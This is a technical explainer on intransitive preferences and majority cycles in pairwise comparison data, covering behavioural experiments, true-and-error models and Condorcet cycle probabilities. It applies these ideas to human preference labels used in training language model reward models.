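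A small change to the example makes the cycle as strong as possible. Suppose A pays $4 million and C pays $2 million, each with probability p. Then A beats B with probability p, and B beats C with the same probability. C beats A unless A pays $4 million and C pays $2 million, so C wins with probability 1 − p². All three probabilities are equal when p = 1 − p², which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Usiskin found that no three independent values can make all three probabilities higher than this. Butler and Pogrebna give this figure for options with three equally likely outcomes, but comparing such options can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/9, so Usiskin's more general statement is the right one.

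| Options in the loop | Ceiling for any mixture of rankings | Ceiling for independent values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.732 |
| Very many | approaches 1 | approaches 0.75 |

*On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) gives an exact test for whether independent values can produce a given cycle of three. They can if and only if the smallest probability plus the product of the other two is at most 1. The portfolios just pass, at 5/9 + 4/9 = 1. The 45/30/25 population fails, at 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 1.075, so independent values cannot produce its cycle even though its weakest majority is well below 0.618. The paper also calculates that the cyclic probability triples independent values can produce fill a volume of about 0.0112 in each direction of the loop, a little over half of the 1/48 for mixtures of rankings.

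The lower ceiling applies when one rater compares language models whose answers vary in quality. If each model's answer is drawn independently and the rater ranks all possible answers in a fixed order, the smallest of the three win probabilities in a cycle of three models cannot exceed 0.618. A stronger cycle would need another cause, such as raters who disagree with each other.

### When different raters label different pairs

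All these limits assume that each label is one person's answer, and labels decided by majority vote can exceed them. In the 45/30/25 population, the probabilities from three-rater votes (0.78, 0.84 and 0.57) add up to 2.20. With three groups of equal size, all three probabilities approach 1 as the panel grows. Makhijani and Ugander prove a similar result for their model of votes across attributes, where three attributes are enough to bring every probability in a loop of any length arbitrarily close to 1.

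The limits also assume that the same mix of raters judges every pair. Suppose half of the raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. If only the ABC raters compare A with B and B with C, and only the CBA raters compare A with C, then in the pooled data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1. These probabilities sum to 3, the highest possible total. If equal numbers of both types had judged every pair, all three comparisons would have been tied.

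Here the cycle comes entirely from the assignment of raters to pairs. Two types of error-free rater cannot produce a majority cycle if their proportions are the same on every pair. The proof of the ceiling does not apply here because it relies on the number of the three claims that one randomly drawn rater agrees with, and in these data no rater judged all three.

A less extreme imbalance is harder to spot. Suppose 60% of raters hold the ranking A, B, C and 40% hold C, B, A, so the population prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.60. If the team that labels A against C has the opposite proportions, the pooled data contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.60. These probabilities add up to 1.80, which is below the limit of 2. A sum statistically significantly above 2 is a sign of a problem with the pooling, but a sum below 2 is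 no evidence that raters were assigned evenly.

Such imbalances can arise unintentionally. A developer may send difficult comparisons to experts and easy ones to crowdworkers, or add a response from a new model after the original raters have left.

How much the choice of raters matters depends on how different the groups are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. On the 2,885 comparisons where both pairs of raters were unanimous, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This rate could arise even if the groups did not differ, because two raters are a very small sample. Leaving ties aside, two pairs drawn from a single population that splits 80 to 20 would contradict each other in about 11% of the cases where both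 were unanimous. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' overall win rates by less than three percentage points. Average shifts of that size would reverse only close comparisons, though these are the comparisons that make up weak cycles.

The simplest protection is to assign raters to pairs at random. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that if the raters for each pair are drawn independently from the same population, the share who prefer one response is an unbiased estimate of the pooled probability, with variance inversely proportional to the number of labels. Without random assignment, collecting more labels reduces the variance but does not remove any bias.

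Raw labels can form a circle even when raters are assigned at random. If three different raters from the 45/30/25 population each label one of the three pairs, their answers form a circle about 32% of the time. A developer can avoid this by having one person judge all the pairs for a prompt, as OpenAI did when its contractors ranked several responses at once. A single ranking cannot contain a circle, but it gives no information about how other raters would have ranked the same responses.

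With records of who labelled what, a developer can check afterwards which raters were assigned to which pairs. Jha recommends keeping each rater's labels and reporting which pool they came from. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of scored responses, omits rater identities, so nobody can check its assignment. If the records exist and the groups are known, a developer can estimate each group's probabilities separately and combine them in the same proportions for every pair. This requires some labels from every group on every pair. In the example with two opposite types, no ABC rater compared A with C, so reweighting cannot supply the missing labels.

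## What pooled comparisons cannot show about individual raters

The majority cycle in the 45/30/25 population comes entirely from consistent raters, but nobody could tell that from the pooled probabilities of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.55. The same probabilities would result if 55% of raters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, 25% had the reverse circular preferences, 15% ranked the responses A, B, C and 5% ranked them B, A, C. The share of raters with circular preferences could be anything from zero to 80%. It can't be higher because each group with the same circular preferences adds equally to all three probabilities, so at least 20% of raters must have a ranking to produce the gap of 0.20 between the largest and the smallest.

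### Opposite populations with the same proportions

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a comment on the work of Regenwetter and colleagues, gives two examples of this. Someone compares A, B and C in 100 blocks of questions, each containing every pair once. The table shows how many blocks produced each pattern of answers.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
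| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Circle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Reverse circle | 0 | 34 |
| Share of choices for A over B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Share of choices for B over C | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Share of choices for C over A | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Every pattern in Example 1 is transitive and every pattern in Example 2 is circular, but the pooled proportions are almost identical. In both examples, the pooled proportions violate weak stochastic transitivity and satisfy the triangle inequality. The same would be true if the 100 blocks came from 100 different raters.

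A pooled table without a cycle also cannot show whether individual raters are transitive. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) describes a population in which one third of people rank the options A, B, C, one third prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and one third have the reverse of those circular preferences. The two circular groups cancel out, so the pooled probabilities of A over B, B over C and A over C are all 2/3. These satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity, although two thirds of the people are intransitive. The majorities would still follow the order A, B, C if only 1% of raters had that ranking and the rest split evenly between the two circular groups.

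Pooled probabilities can prove that some raters are circular only when they break the limits from the previous section. A circular rater agrees with all three claims in a loop, and any other rater agrees with at most two. So if the three probabilities add up to 2.10, at least 10% of raters must have circular preferences, assuming that nobody makes errors and the same mix of raters judges every pair.

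### Tversky's gambles

The dispute over whether individuals have circular preferences goes back to an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to intransitive choices. They chose between five gambles, whose chances of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prizes fell. Tversky showed each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. He expected some people to choose in a circle because they would ignore a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, but would notice the difference between the two extreme gambles and take the better chance.

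Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it in most of the 20 showings. Some participants' preferences, defined this way, formed cycles, so he concluded that individuals can be intransitive.

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky's statistical test was wrong. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, so when the observed proportions violate it, the closest permitted probabilities lie on the boundary of the permitted region, where the usual chi-square distribution does not apply. With the right distribution, only one of Tversky's violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

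They also raised the more basic objection that even a significant violation could come from a person whose ranking changes between questions, like Jim's adviser. They therefore tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain the data by checking whether the choice proportions lay in the linear ordering polytope. The proportions for six of Tversky's eight participants fell outside it, but only one participant's significantly.

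The team then applied this test to 107 datasets that pooled choices across participants. Twelve lay outside the polytope, four of them significantly at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 107 tests if every true table lay on the boundary, and fewer if most lay well inside. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the resulting 54 sets of choices, two lay significantly outside the polytope, and both came from the same student. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it rejected 77% of simulated datasets whose true probabilities were random points outside the polytope.

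Transitive preferences could explain nearly all of the data, but these results do not establish that the participants' preferences were transitive, because Birnbaum's Example 2 also lies inside the polytope.

Many earlier studies counted the circular triples in people's answers, a number that depends heavily on which pair is reversed. Suppose someone choosing between integers from 0 to 101 always prefers the larger one, except that they prefer 0 to 101. This single reversal creates 100 circular triples. If their only exception were preferring 0 to 2, there would be just one. In the replication, the two datasets with significant violations contained 29 and 46 circular triples, while some datasets with up to 55 showed no significant violation.

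### Separating errors from preferences

Birnbaum also objected to the assumption that answers are independent. In data from many people, individual differences make this assumption false, because one answer from a person helps predict that person's next answer. He checked this with 327 people who had each answered the same ten questions about gambles twice. On one question, 78% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 55% expected under independence. He could clearly reject independence on all ten questions.

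The assumption also seems to fail within individuals. For 15 of the 18 students in the replication of Tversky's experiment, blocks of choices close together in time resembled each other more than blocks far apart. Their preferences may have drifted during the experiment.

Birnbaum prefers a "true-and-error" model, in which each person has fixed preferences within a block of questions and sometimes makes a random mistake. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer a safe gamble to a risky one, and everyone errs on this question with probability e. If they answer it twice, the probability of choosing the safe gamble both times is

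p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

and the probability of giving two different answers is 2e(1 − e). The second formula does not contain p, so the rate of reversals gives the error rate directly. If 18% of people reverse their answer, the error rate is 10%. The rate at which people repeat each answer then gives p. For the question on which 78% of people repeated their answer, the model estimates that 72% truly preferred the safe gamble and that the error rate was 12%.

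For three options, the model allows eight patterns of true preference, six transitive and two circular, and has a separate error rate for each pair. The circular patterns may have any share, including zero, so the data can provide evidence for or against transitivity.

Birnbaum illustrates the difference with invented data from 200 blocks. The pooled proportions are 0.795 for A over B, 0.600 for B over C and 0.595 for C over A. Their sum is 1.99, just under the limit of 2, so they pass the polytope test for a mixture of rankings. But the full circle (A over B, B over C and C over A) appears in 71 blocks, compared with about 55 if the three answers were independent. The true-and-error model fits the full response patterns well with a mixture of 66% circular and 34% transitive preferences, and no purely transitive mixture fits.

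He and the team he was criticising mostly agreed about the evidence from real people. He and a colleague had estimated that only 1% of the 327 people in the experiment were truly intransitive on the three gambles they analysed. Among the 183 most reliable participants, 77% showed the same transitive order and 9% showed its reverse.

One student in the replication may have been an exception. This student chose C over B 80% of the time, D over C 85%, E over D 90% and B over E 80%. These add up to 3.35, above the limit of 3 that transitivity sets for a loop of four, and the student made all four choices together in 12 of 20 repetitions. The polytope test still did not reject transitivity (p = 0.09). Birnbaum calculated a probability of 0.008 for so many complete loops, but noted that there are five ways to pick four gambles from five, so the result could be due to chance.

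### Experiments that find intransitive individuals

Stronger evidence came from Butler and Pogrebna, who designed lotteries to provoke circles, starting from the portfolio paradox described earlier. They gave 100 students 11 sets of three lotteries. The students compared every pair in each set twice, and between the two comparisons they ranked all three lotteries.

In the most striking set of lotteries, X paid £15, £15 or £3 and Z paid £27, £5 or £5, each with equal probability, while Y paid £10 for certain. In the first round, 59 students chose in a circle, preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, and none chose in the reverse circle. In the second round, 60 students chose in one circle or the other. According to Butler and Pogrebna, a single ranking with random errors can produce circles at most 25% of the time. Drawing a new ranking for each question can produce a particular circle at most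 30% of the time.

The pooled proportions were 0.715 for Y over X, 0.645 for Z over Y and 0.73 for X over Z, which add up to 2.09. These figures alone show only that at least 9% of the answer patterns were circular, while the actual share was about 60%.

When students ranked all three lotteries, they put Y first 48.5% of the time, but they chose Y over Z only 35.5% of the time when they saw just those two. Anyone who ranks Y first must prefer Y to Z, so no stable mixture of rankings can produce both numbers. People may compare two lotteries differently when a third is present.

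Across ten sets of lotteries, 26.5% of patterns were circular, compared with 6% in the eleventh set, which served as a control.

Birnbaum reanalyzed these data in 2020 with the true-and-error model and found convincing evidence of circular preferences in three of the 11 sets, where an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of people held them. Averaged over all the sets, about 18% of people had this circle as their true preference. Choosing whichever lottery is more likely to pay more would produce a circle in the opposite direction, so that rule cannot explain the result.

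The set with the highest share fitted the model poorly, though. After the ranking task, 33 students moved away from the circle and 13 moved towards it, but under the model, true preferences stay the same, so about equal numbers should move each way. The other two sets do not have this problem, so they are better evidence. Birnbaum had been sceptical of earlier claims, which makes his agreement here more persuasive.

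#### Response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the speed of people's choices to separate preferences from errors. People choose more slowly and make more errors when two options seem nearly equal. If errors caused the intransitive cycles, most cycles should contain at least one slow choice. The economists examined two earlier experiments on lotteries and called a choice slow if it took longer than that participant's median. In one experiment, 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity contained only fast choices, and in the other, 90% did.

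Their stricter, formal test infers that a person prefers A to B if, within every time limit, the person chose A at least as often as B. If the inferred preferences form a cycle, no transitive preference with random noise can explain the data, whatever the distribution of the noise, as long as the noise averages zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices. Both experiments contained a substantial number of such cycles.

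Telling circular preferences from changing rankings depends on the assumption about speed. Jim's adviser puts the alumni centre one place above the library on two days, and two places below it on the third. If she answers faster when her preference is larger, her choices of the library are the fastest, and the test correctly shows no preference between the two. If she always answers at the same speed, the only evidence is that she chose the alumni centre twice as often. The test would then indicate circular preferences, although her ranking is transitive every day.

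Together, these studies make it likely that some people have circular preferences over some lotteries. But none of them tested judgments of text, and researchers found the sets of lotteries with the most circular preferences by deliberately searching for such preferences. So the studies are a poor guide to how many raters of chatbot responses are intransitive.

### Rater types in preference data

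Even if every rater is consistent, pooled comparisons don't generally show which rankings the raters hold. The 45/30/25 population is an exception. Its three probabilities add up to exactly 2, which is possible only if every rater holds one of the three rankings that follow the loop's order. Subtracting each probability from 1 then gives the share of raters who hold one of those rankings.

The snack experiment is more typical. Si gives a mixture of rankings that reproduces its three pooled proportions, and it is easy to construct another:

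| Ranking | Si's mixture | Another mixture |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% | 42% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% | 39% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% | 0% |
| M&M's, KitKat, Fruit Snacks | 0% | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% | 3% |

More comparisons of the same kind could never distinguish the two mixtures. Asking people for their favourite of the three would distinguish them, because nobody in Si's mixture would pick M&M's, while 16% of people in the other mixture would.

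#### Why three responses help

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a similar result for noisy raters. In their model, each response has known features, such as relevance and style, and a rater's utility is a weighted sum of these features. Raters differ in their weights and choose with logistic noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If half of the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, the pooled probability is 1/2 for every pair, however strong the raters' preferences are. Two strongly opposed groups therefore produce the same pooled probabilities as raters who choose at random.

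Choices among three responses can distinguish these populations. Suppose one group assigns the responses utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and the other assigns them −2, 0 and 2. Overall, 44% of the population picks the first response, 12% the second and 44% the third. Raters choosing at random would pick each response a third of the time.

The general claim that choices among three responses identify the full distribution of weights rests on a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues. The theorem assumes infinitely many raters, at least one answer from each, enough variation in the features, and utilities that are linear in those features. It also assumes that every rater has utilities, so it cannot be used to detect circular preferences.

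The proof that pairs are insufficient applies only when each rater makes one comparison. Asking each rater to compare the same two responses twice, and recording who gave each answer, would distinguish the opposed groups from coin flippers. If the utility gap between the responses is 2, raters in the opposed groups would repeat their answer 79% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flippers.

Pairwise comparisons can also be enough if the number of types is known and small. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that pairwise probabilities determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types except in rare special cases. This requires at least five options, because four options give only six pairs for seven unknowns, while five give ten pairs for nine unknowns.

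The problem gets harder with more types. *MoPLEx* (2026) models raters who rank several responses by repeatedly picking the best of those that remain, with Bradley-Terry noise (the Plackett-Luce model). It shows that for k types, some distinct mixtures produce the same distribution of rankings of m responses whenever m is at most 2k − 1. In its experiments with three and four types, methods that used only pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing at recovering the types.

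#### Lasting disagreement and strength of preference

Anonymous labels cannot show whether raters firmly disagree with each other or individually waver, however many labels a developer collects. Si's example of a 60% share could reflect either. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that raters have no preference and are guessing because the form requires an answer.

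Asking raters the same question twice distinguishes lasting disagreement between raters from inconsistency in each rater's answers. Two raters drawn at random from the 45/30/25 population disagree about A and B 42% of the time, but a rater who answers twice never changes their answer. If every rater instead chose A independently with probability 0.7 each time, two answers from the same rater would also differ 42% of the time. The gap between the disagreement rate for two raters and the rate for one rater answering twice measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. Letting raters report no preference would show how many are guessing.

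Because comparisons do not record the size of preferences, the pooled majority can also favour the response with the lower average utility. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of raters slightly prefer one response, by a utility gap of 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The pooled probability of choosing the offensive response is 0.56, although its average utility is 0.6 lower than the alternative's. Raters who all had the same mild preference for that response could produce the same probability.

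### Data that would settle the matter

A developer who wants to know whether a majority cycle comes from consistent raters needs to collect more than vote counts for each pair.

| Data | What they show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identifiers, with each rater judging all three pairs | Whether one person's answers form a circle | Whether the circle is a preference or a mistake |
| Repeated questions to the same rater | The error rate on each pair | Whether anyone's preferences are circular, if nothing links a rater's answers on different pairs |
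| Full rankings, or a favourite out of three | Which rankings or utilities consistent raters hold | Whether anyone's preferences are circular |

Repeated questions alone cannot distinguish Birnbaum's two examples. If each pattern belonged to a different rater who never made errors, everyone in both populations would repeat every answer. Rater identifiers would distinguish the examples by showing that each rater in Example 2 has circular preferences. Real raters make mistakes, so a developer needs both repeated questions and rater identifiers. The smallest useful design asks each rater about all three pairs twice, which takes six questions per rater instead of one.

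Only a sample of raters and prompts needs repeated questions. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting ordinary labels for most of the data and repeated answers on a smaller subset. The repeats should be far enough apart that raters don't remember their earlier answers, because repeating an error from memory would make it look like a firm preference. Experimenters therefore put unrelated questions in between.

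Full rankings identify rater types more efficiently, but they force every rater's answers to be transitive. The students in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment had to rank the lotteries X, Y and Z, even though more than half of them had just given circular answers about the same three.

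## Which populations of raters produce cycles, and with what probability

Even if every rater has a ranking, a majority cycle can arise in two ways. It can come from the population's mix of rankings, as with the 45/30/25 mix (a population cycle), or from chance when a developer asks only a few raters (a sample cycle).

### Population cycles and sample cycles

A population can have a cycle when a panel drawn from it does not, or the reverse. Three raters drawn at random from the 45/30/25 population produce a cycle only if each has a different ranking. This happens with probability 6 × 0.45 × 0.30 × 0.25, or about 20%, so most panels of three have no cycle even though the population does.

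Suppose 52% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, while 24% rank them B, C, A and 24% rank them C, A, B. This population has no cycle, because more than half of the raters share one ranking. But a panel of 101 raters drawn from it often includes fewer than 51 who rank them A, B, C, and the panel's votes then usually form a cycle.

The table shows how often a panel's votes form a cycle.

| Population | 3 raters | 101 raters | 1,001 raters |
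|---|---|---|---|
| 45% ABC, 30% BCA, 25% CAB | 20% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 52% ABC, 24% BCA, 24% CAB | 18% | 34% | 10% |
| All six rankings equally common | 6% | 9% | 9% |

A cycle in the votes of 101 raters is only about two and a half times as likely under the 45/30/25 population as under the 52/24/24 population, so it is weak evidence that the population itself has a cycle. With enough raters, these two populations can be told apart, but adding raters makes little difference in the last row, where every pair is exactly tied.

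### When every ranking is equally likely

Most published probabilities of Condorcet's paradox depend on the assumption in that last row, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. Each rater independently picks a ranking uniformly at random. Every true pooled probability is then 1/2, so the population has no majority cycle and any cycle in a panel is a sample cycle.

Three raters ranking three options can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle appears only if the raters hold the three different rankings that follow one loop, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. There are six such combinations for each direction of the loop, so if all combinations are equally likely, the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%. It rises towards a limit of 8.8% as the panel grows.

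With three options and an odd number of raters, a cycle occurs exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. With more options, a panel can have a winner and still have a cycle among the remaining options. So when the number of raters is odd, the probability of a cycle is at least the probability of having no winner. *Generating random weak orders and the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Maassen and Bezembinder) gives the figures for three and five raters in the table below. The last column follows from formulas in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* (Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari).

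| Options | No winner, 3 raters | No winner, 5 raters | No winner, very many raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 13.9% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 25.1% | 31.5% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 39.7% | 48.9% |

The calculation uses a simple way to generate random rankings: each rater gives every option an independent random score between 0 and 1, then sorts the options by score. Suppose three raters give A the scores x, y and z. They score a given rival below A with probabilities x, y and z, so A wins a majority against that rival with probability

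xy + xz + yz − 2xyz.

Given A's scores, its contests with different rivals are independent, so the probability that A beats all n − 1 rivals is the probability that it beats a given rival, raised to the power n − 1. To get the probability that a winner exists, we average this over x, y and z and multiply by n, because any of the n options could be the winner.

The pattern in the table holds generally. Kim and Shin (2026) proved in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* that, for an odd panel of at least three raters, each additional option makes a winner less likely. They also proved that each additional pair of raters makes a winner less likely when there are at least three options. Sauermann (2022) determined in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* how quickly the probability falls as the number of options grows.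 With three raters and a large number n of options, the probability of a winner is about 2.78/√n, or about 3% for 10,000 options.

### Clear majorities make cycles rarer

Impartial culture overstates the probability of a cycle for most populations. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) proved in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that it makes cycles most likely for three options and very large panels, provided the population itself satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

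Cycles can persist in large panels only if the population is evenly split on all three pairs. Suppose instead that most of the population prefers A to B. A large panel will almost certainly agree, so the only possible cycle is A over B, B over C and C over A. But B over C and C over A cannot each have the support of at least half of the population, because transitivity would then require at least half to prefer B to A. A clear majority therefore opposes one of these two comparisons, and a large panel will reproduce that majority.

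Among populations with three such ties, impartial culture gives the highest probability of a cycle. Other tied populations may never produce one. For example, if half the raters rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A, every pair is tied in the population, but an odd panel never produces a cycle because one of the two rankings always has a majority.

The limiting formula in Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari depends on ties in the same way for any number of options. In the limit, the result is certain for every pair with a majority in the population and random only for tied pairs.

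One simulation tried to make impartial culture more realistic by allowing voters to be indifferent between options, and the probability of a cycle among three options fell from 8.8% to 5.6%. Tsetlin and colleagues point out that, by the theorem, any departure from impartial culture would have reduced it, realistic or not, unless the new population was itself cyclic. The drop is therefore no evidence that indifference explains why cycles are rare.

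The theorem does not cover small panels. Tsetlin and colleagues give an example to make this point, and the 52/24/24 population is a version of it. With 101 raters, this population produces cycles about four times as often as impartial culture does.

It also doesn't cover populations that already contain a cycle. Sauermann found the lowest possible probability of a Condorcet winner for any odd number of raters and any number of options. The probability is lowest when the population is divided equally among the rankings that follow one loop from different starting points. Three raters drawn from such a population have no Condorcet winner among three options 22% of the time, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture. Sauermann also notes that in practice some options are usually better than others, which makes a winner more likely.

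Another approach is to pick the population itself at random, with every division of the raters among the six rankings equally likely. A cycle then occurs with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, got about 6% from a simulation and concluded that cycles are not rare even with three responses. But real populations do not arise this way, so the figure does not predict how often real raters will produce a cycle.

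### Many responses, few raters

Liu and colleagues also proved a much stronger result about language model training. If m raters, at least three, rank n responses, the probability that their majorities contain at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

The theorem holds under impartial culture and under the Plackett-Luce model from the previous section, which allows some responses to be better than others. In that model, each response has a positive weight λ, and a rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The theorem requires all weights to lie between two fixed positive numbers, so that no response is overwhelmingly better or worse than another.

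#### The proof

The proof begins by dividing the responses into non-overlapping groups of three. Under impartial culture, we can again generate each rater's ranking from independent random scores, one per response. Different groups therefore depend on different scores, so whether one group forms a cycle is independent of whether another does.

With three raters, each group of three responses forms a cycle with probability 1/18. If the number of responses n is a multiple of three, the probability that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 44% for 30 responses and at least 99.7% for 300. The true probability is higher because this bound leaves out cycles that involve responses from different groups. For nine responses, the bound is only 16%, but the probability of having no Condorcet winner is 30%.

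Four consistent raters cannot form a majority cycle on three responses. A strict majority of four is three, so the cycle's three preferences would need at least nine votes in total. Each rater can agree with at most two of these preferences, which gives at most eight votes. Liu and colleagues therefore use groups of four responses when there are four raters.

The Luce model can also be described with independent scores. Each rater draws a score for every response from an exponential distribution whose rate is the response's weight, then ranks the responses from the lowest score to the highest. Separate groups are again independent, and because the weights are bounded, each group forms a cycle with at least some fixed positive probability.

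#### What happens as the panel grows

The probability in this theorem approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, with the number of raters held fixed. Adding raters can lower this probability, which follows from the pairwise probabilities of the Luce model.

Take three responses whose weights add up to S. A rater ranks A above B either by picking A first, or by picking C first and then A:

P(A over B) = λ(A)/S + [λ(C)/S] × [λ(A)/(λ(A) + λ(B))] = λ(A)/(λ(A) + λ(B)).

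This probability does not depend on C's weight, or on the weight of any other response besides A and B, because at whatever stage the first of the two is picked, it is A with this same probability. If each response has the score s = ln λ, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. A Luce population therefore satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and cannot have a population cycle, so every cycle that the theorem guarantees under this model is a sample cycle.

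For a fixed set of responses with distinct weights, the probability of a cycle tends to zero as the panel grows. If the weights of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, a panel of three raters produces a cycle with probability 1/30, or 3.3%. With 101 raters, the probability is below 0.1%, because the panel would have to reverse either the population's 75% majority for A over C, or both its 60% majority for A over B and its 67% majority for B over C.

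The theorem's guarantee weakens with every additional rater. If no weight is more than twice another, the proof shows that each group of three responses forms a cycle with probability at least (1/24)^m for m raters (except when m is 4). With three raters, this guarantees an even chance of at least one cycle among about 29,000 responses; with five, it takes about 17 million. These bounds are very loose, and cycles would appear with far fewer responses in practice.

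Cycles still become almost certain for a fixed panel as the number of responses grows. If all the weights lie in a fixed range, a long list must contain many responses with almost equal weights, and a few raters will order these almost at random. The resulting cycles may therefore involve only responses that the population barely distinguishes.

Adding raters also has a different effect from adding responses in other models. In a Mallows population, a ranking's frequency falls exponentially with the minimum number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn it into a reference ranking. For a fixed set of options, the probability that the reference ranking's top option is the Condorcet winner tends to 1 as raters are added. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, call this limit trivial and study how quickly the probability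 approaches it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, and they argue that cycles can help training methods based on Nash equilibria preserve minority preferences. The first claim is correct if "human preferences" means the majorities of the panel, because no single set of scores can reproduce a cycle. If it means the preferences of the population that the panel represents, the Luce model is a poor example, because a reward model that gives each response the score ln λ matches that population exactly, and the panel's cycles are sampling error. Showing that a scalar reward model misrepresents a population would require a population that has a cycle itself, such as the 45/30/25 mix, or one that violates the Bradley-Terry model in some other way.

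### Populations that cannot cycle

Some populations cannot have a majority cycle. The reason is easiest to see by asking what a cycle requires.

Suppose majorities prefer A to B and C to A. Raters with the ranking C, A, B hold both preferences, raters with the reverse ranking B, A, C hold neither, and everyone else holds exactly one. So

P(A over B) + P(C over A) = 1 + (share of CAB raters) − (share of BAC raters).

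The shares of raters in two majorities add up to more than 1, so CAB raters must outnumber BAC raters. The same argument applies to the other pairs of majorities, so in any cycle of three, each ranking that follows the loop must be more common than its exact reverse. Condorcet's 60 voters produced a cycle even though eight of them ranked the options CBA and two ranked them BAC. The reverse rankings were more common, with 23 voters for ABC and ten for CAB.

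#### Value restriction

In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen described a broad condition, called value restriction, that rules out cycles. Among every three options, there must be one that all raters agree is not the best, or all agree is not the worst, or all agree is not in the middle. They may disagree about everything else.

Value restriction prevents cycles because the three rankings in a loop put each option first once, second once and last once. If nobody ranks C last, for example, there are no ABC or BAC raters. A cycle in one direction needs ABC raters and a cycle in the other needs BAC raters, so neither is possible. The 45/30/25 population violates value restriction because each option has some raters who put it first, some second and some last.

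Value restriction does not prevent violations of weak stochastic transitivity caused by exact ties. For example, the earlier population split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A is value-restricted, because nobody puts A in the middle, but it still violates weak stochastic transitivity.

#### Single-peaked preferences

Single-peakedness, Duncan Black's condition from 1948, is a special case of value restriction. The options lie along a line, and each rater has a favourite position and likes options less with every step away from it in either direction. If three responses differ only in length and preferences are single-peaked, different raters may favour any of the three, but nobody ranks the medium one last.

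If the raters are ordered by favourite length, the median rater's favourite response then wins a majority against every other response. The median rater and everyone who favours a shorter response prefer it to any longer one. The same reasoning applies to any shorter response, with support coming from the median rater and those who favour longer ones.

A few raters who rank the medium response last need not produce a cycle. A cycle would require the ranking long, short, medium or the ranking short, long, medium to have more raters than its reverse. Enough raters who rank the medium response first can therefore prevent a cycle.

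Noise is a more serious problem. In the earlier 64/36 example, the two noisy types of rater disagreed about length. Both types had single-peaked utilities, but their pooled probabilities still formed a cycle. The raters' answers matched a mixture of rankings, some of which put the medium response last, and no rater would have ranked it last without errors. Single-peakedness therefore protects against cycles only if it holds for the answers raters give, including their mistakes.

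#### Single-crossing types

Single-crossing is a condition on the order of the raters instead of the responses. It holds if the raters can be ordered, perhaps from novices to experts, so that the preference between any two responses switches at most once. If novices prefer a simple explanation and experts prefer a technical one, the preference must change at a single point in that order.

The majority on every pair then agrees with the median rater. Because the preference switches at most once, everyone on at least one side of the median rater shares that rater's preference, and that side plus the median rater makes up at least half of the population. The majorities follow one person's ranking, so they cannot form a cycle.

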